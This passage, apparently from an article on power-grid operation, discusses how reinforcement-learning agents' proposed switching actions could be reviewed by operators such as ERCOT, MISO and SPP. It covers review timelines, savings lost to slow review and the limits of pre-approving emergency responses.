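In both processes, reviewers judge the switching action rather than the method that found it. A company could therefore run a reinforcement-learning agent in its planning office and submit the best actions it finds, much as companies now submit actions found by NewGrid's software. Reviewers already handle proposals from parties with their own interests, such as a wind-farm owner who wants to sell more electricity, and check them against criteria the proposer did not choose. They could check proposals from an agent with a badly designed reward in the same way.

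An operating guide must state when to start and end a switching change, but an agent's policy only gives a choice for each state of the grid. Engineers could run the agent through a year of past congestion and look for a pattern. If the agent split a substation almost only when wind output was high and a certain line was out, they could propose those as the conditions and test them on other days. Without a clear pattern, they would have no conditions to put in a guide.

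Approval would then cover that action under those conditions. It would not cover the agent's next idea, or the same split combined with another.

This approach takes time. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, plans a similar process for early 2027. According to Ruiz's slides, ERCOT will have five business days to publish a proposal, will normally allow 30 days for comments, and will then have 15 days to decide. That is more than seven weeks if each step takes its full time. ERCOT will refuse any change that alters the normal state of breakers at more than three substations or that leaves customers dependent on a single line, as splitting substation C in the triangle would.

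A slow review reduces the savings from switching during a short outage. Suppose a line will be out for six weeks and a switching action would save $100,000 a day. Starting immediately would save $4.2 million, but starting after a four-week review would save only $1.4 million. This is one reason to review switching actions for planned outages well before the outages begin.

Ruiz thinks reviews could be much lighter. Ruiz argues that a reconfiguration is, in engineering terms, a planned outage that operators can reverse, and MISO already processes more than 15,000 outage requests a year. Compared with that volume, 21 switching proposals are a negligible burden. The comparison works well for opening a line or transformer, but it is less convincing for a bus split, which operators may be unable to reverse immediately if the voltage angle across the coupler has grown too large.

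Even a much faster review would be too slow for an action that an agent devises during an emergency. At six studies a month, SPP would need more than three months to study, one by one, the 20 actions that Baidu's agent took in one morning of the 2020 competition.

Companies already use operating guides to prepare for emergencies. An agent could work through simulated failures and propose a response to each for engineers to review. At six studies a month, reviewing one response for the loss of each of the competition grid's 59 lines would take about ten months. Reviewing one for each of the 1,711 possible pairs of lost lines would take almost 24 years. A larger team could work faster, but the right response may also depend on demand and wind, which would multiply the number of cases.

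The hardest emergencies tend to come from combinations of events that nobody prepared for. On 25 May 2025, more than 2 GW of generation in part of MISO's southern region was out for planned work when another 4 GW failed, including a large nuclear unit. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025) describes how MISO declared an emergency, cut back electricity trades between neighbouring areas and reconfigured the grid to reduce the flow through a transmission bottleneck. The flow still reached a critical level, and two utilities had to cut off customers in and around New Orleans. The report does not state whether the reconfiguration came from an existing guide or whether a better reconfiguration was available. An agent might have found one, but operators would have had to judge it during the emergency.
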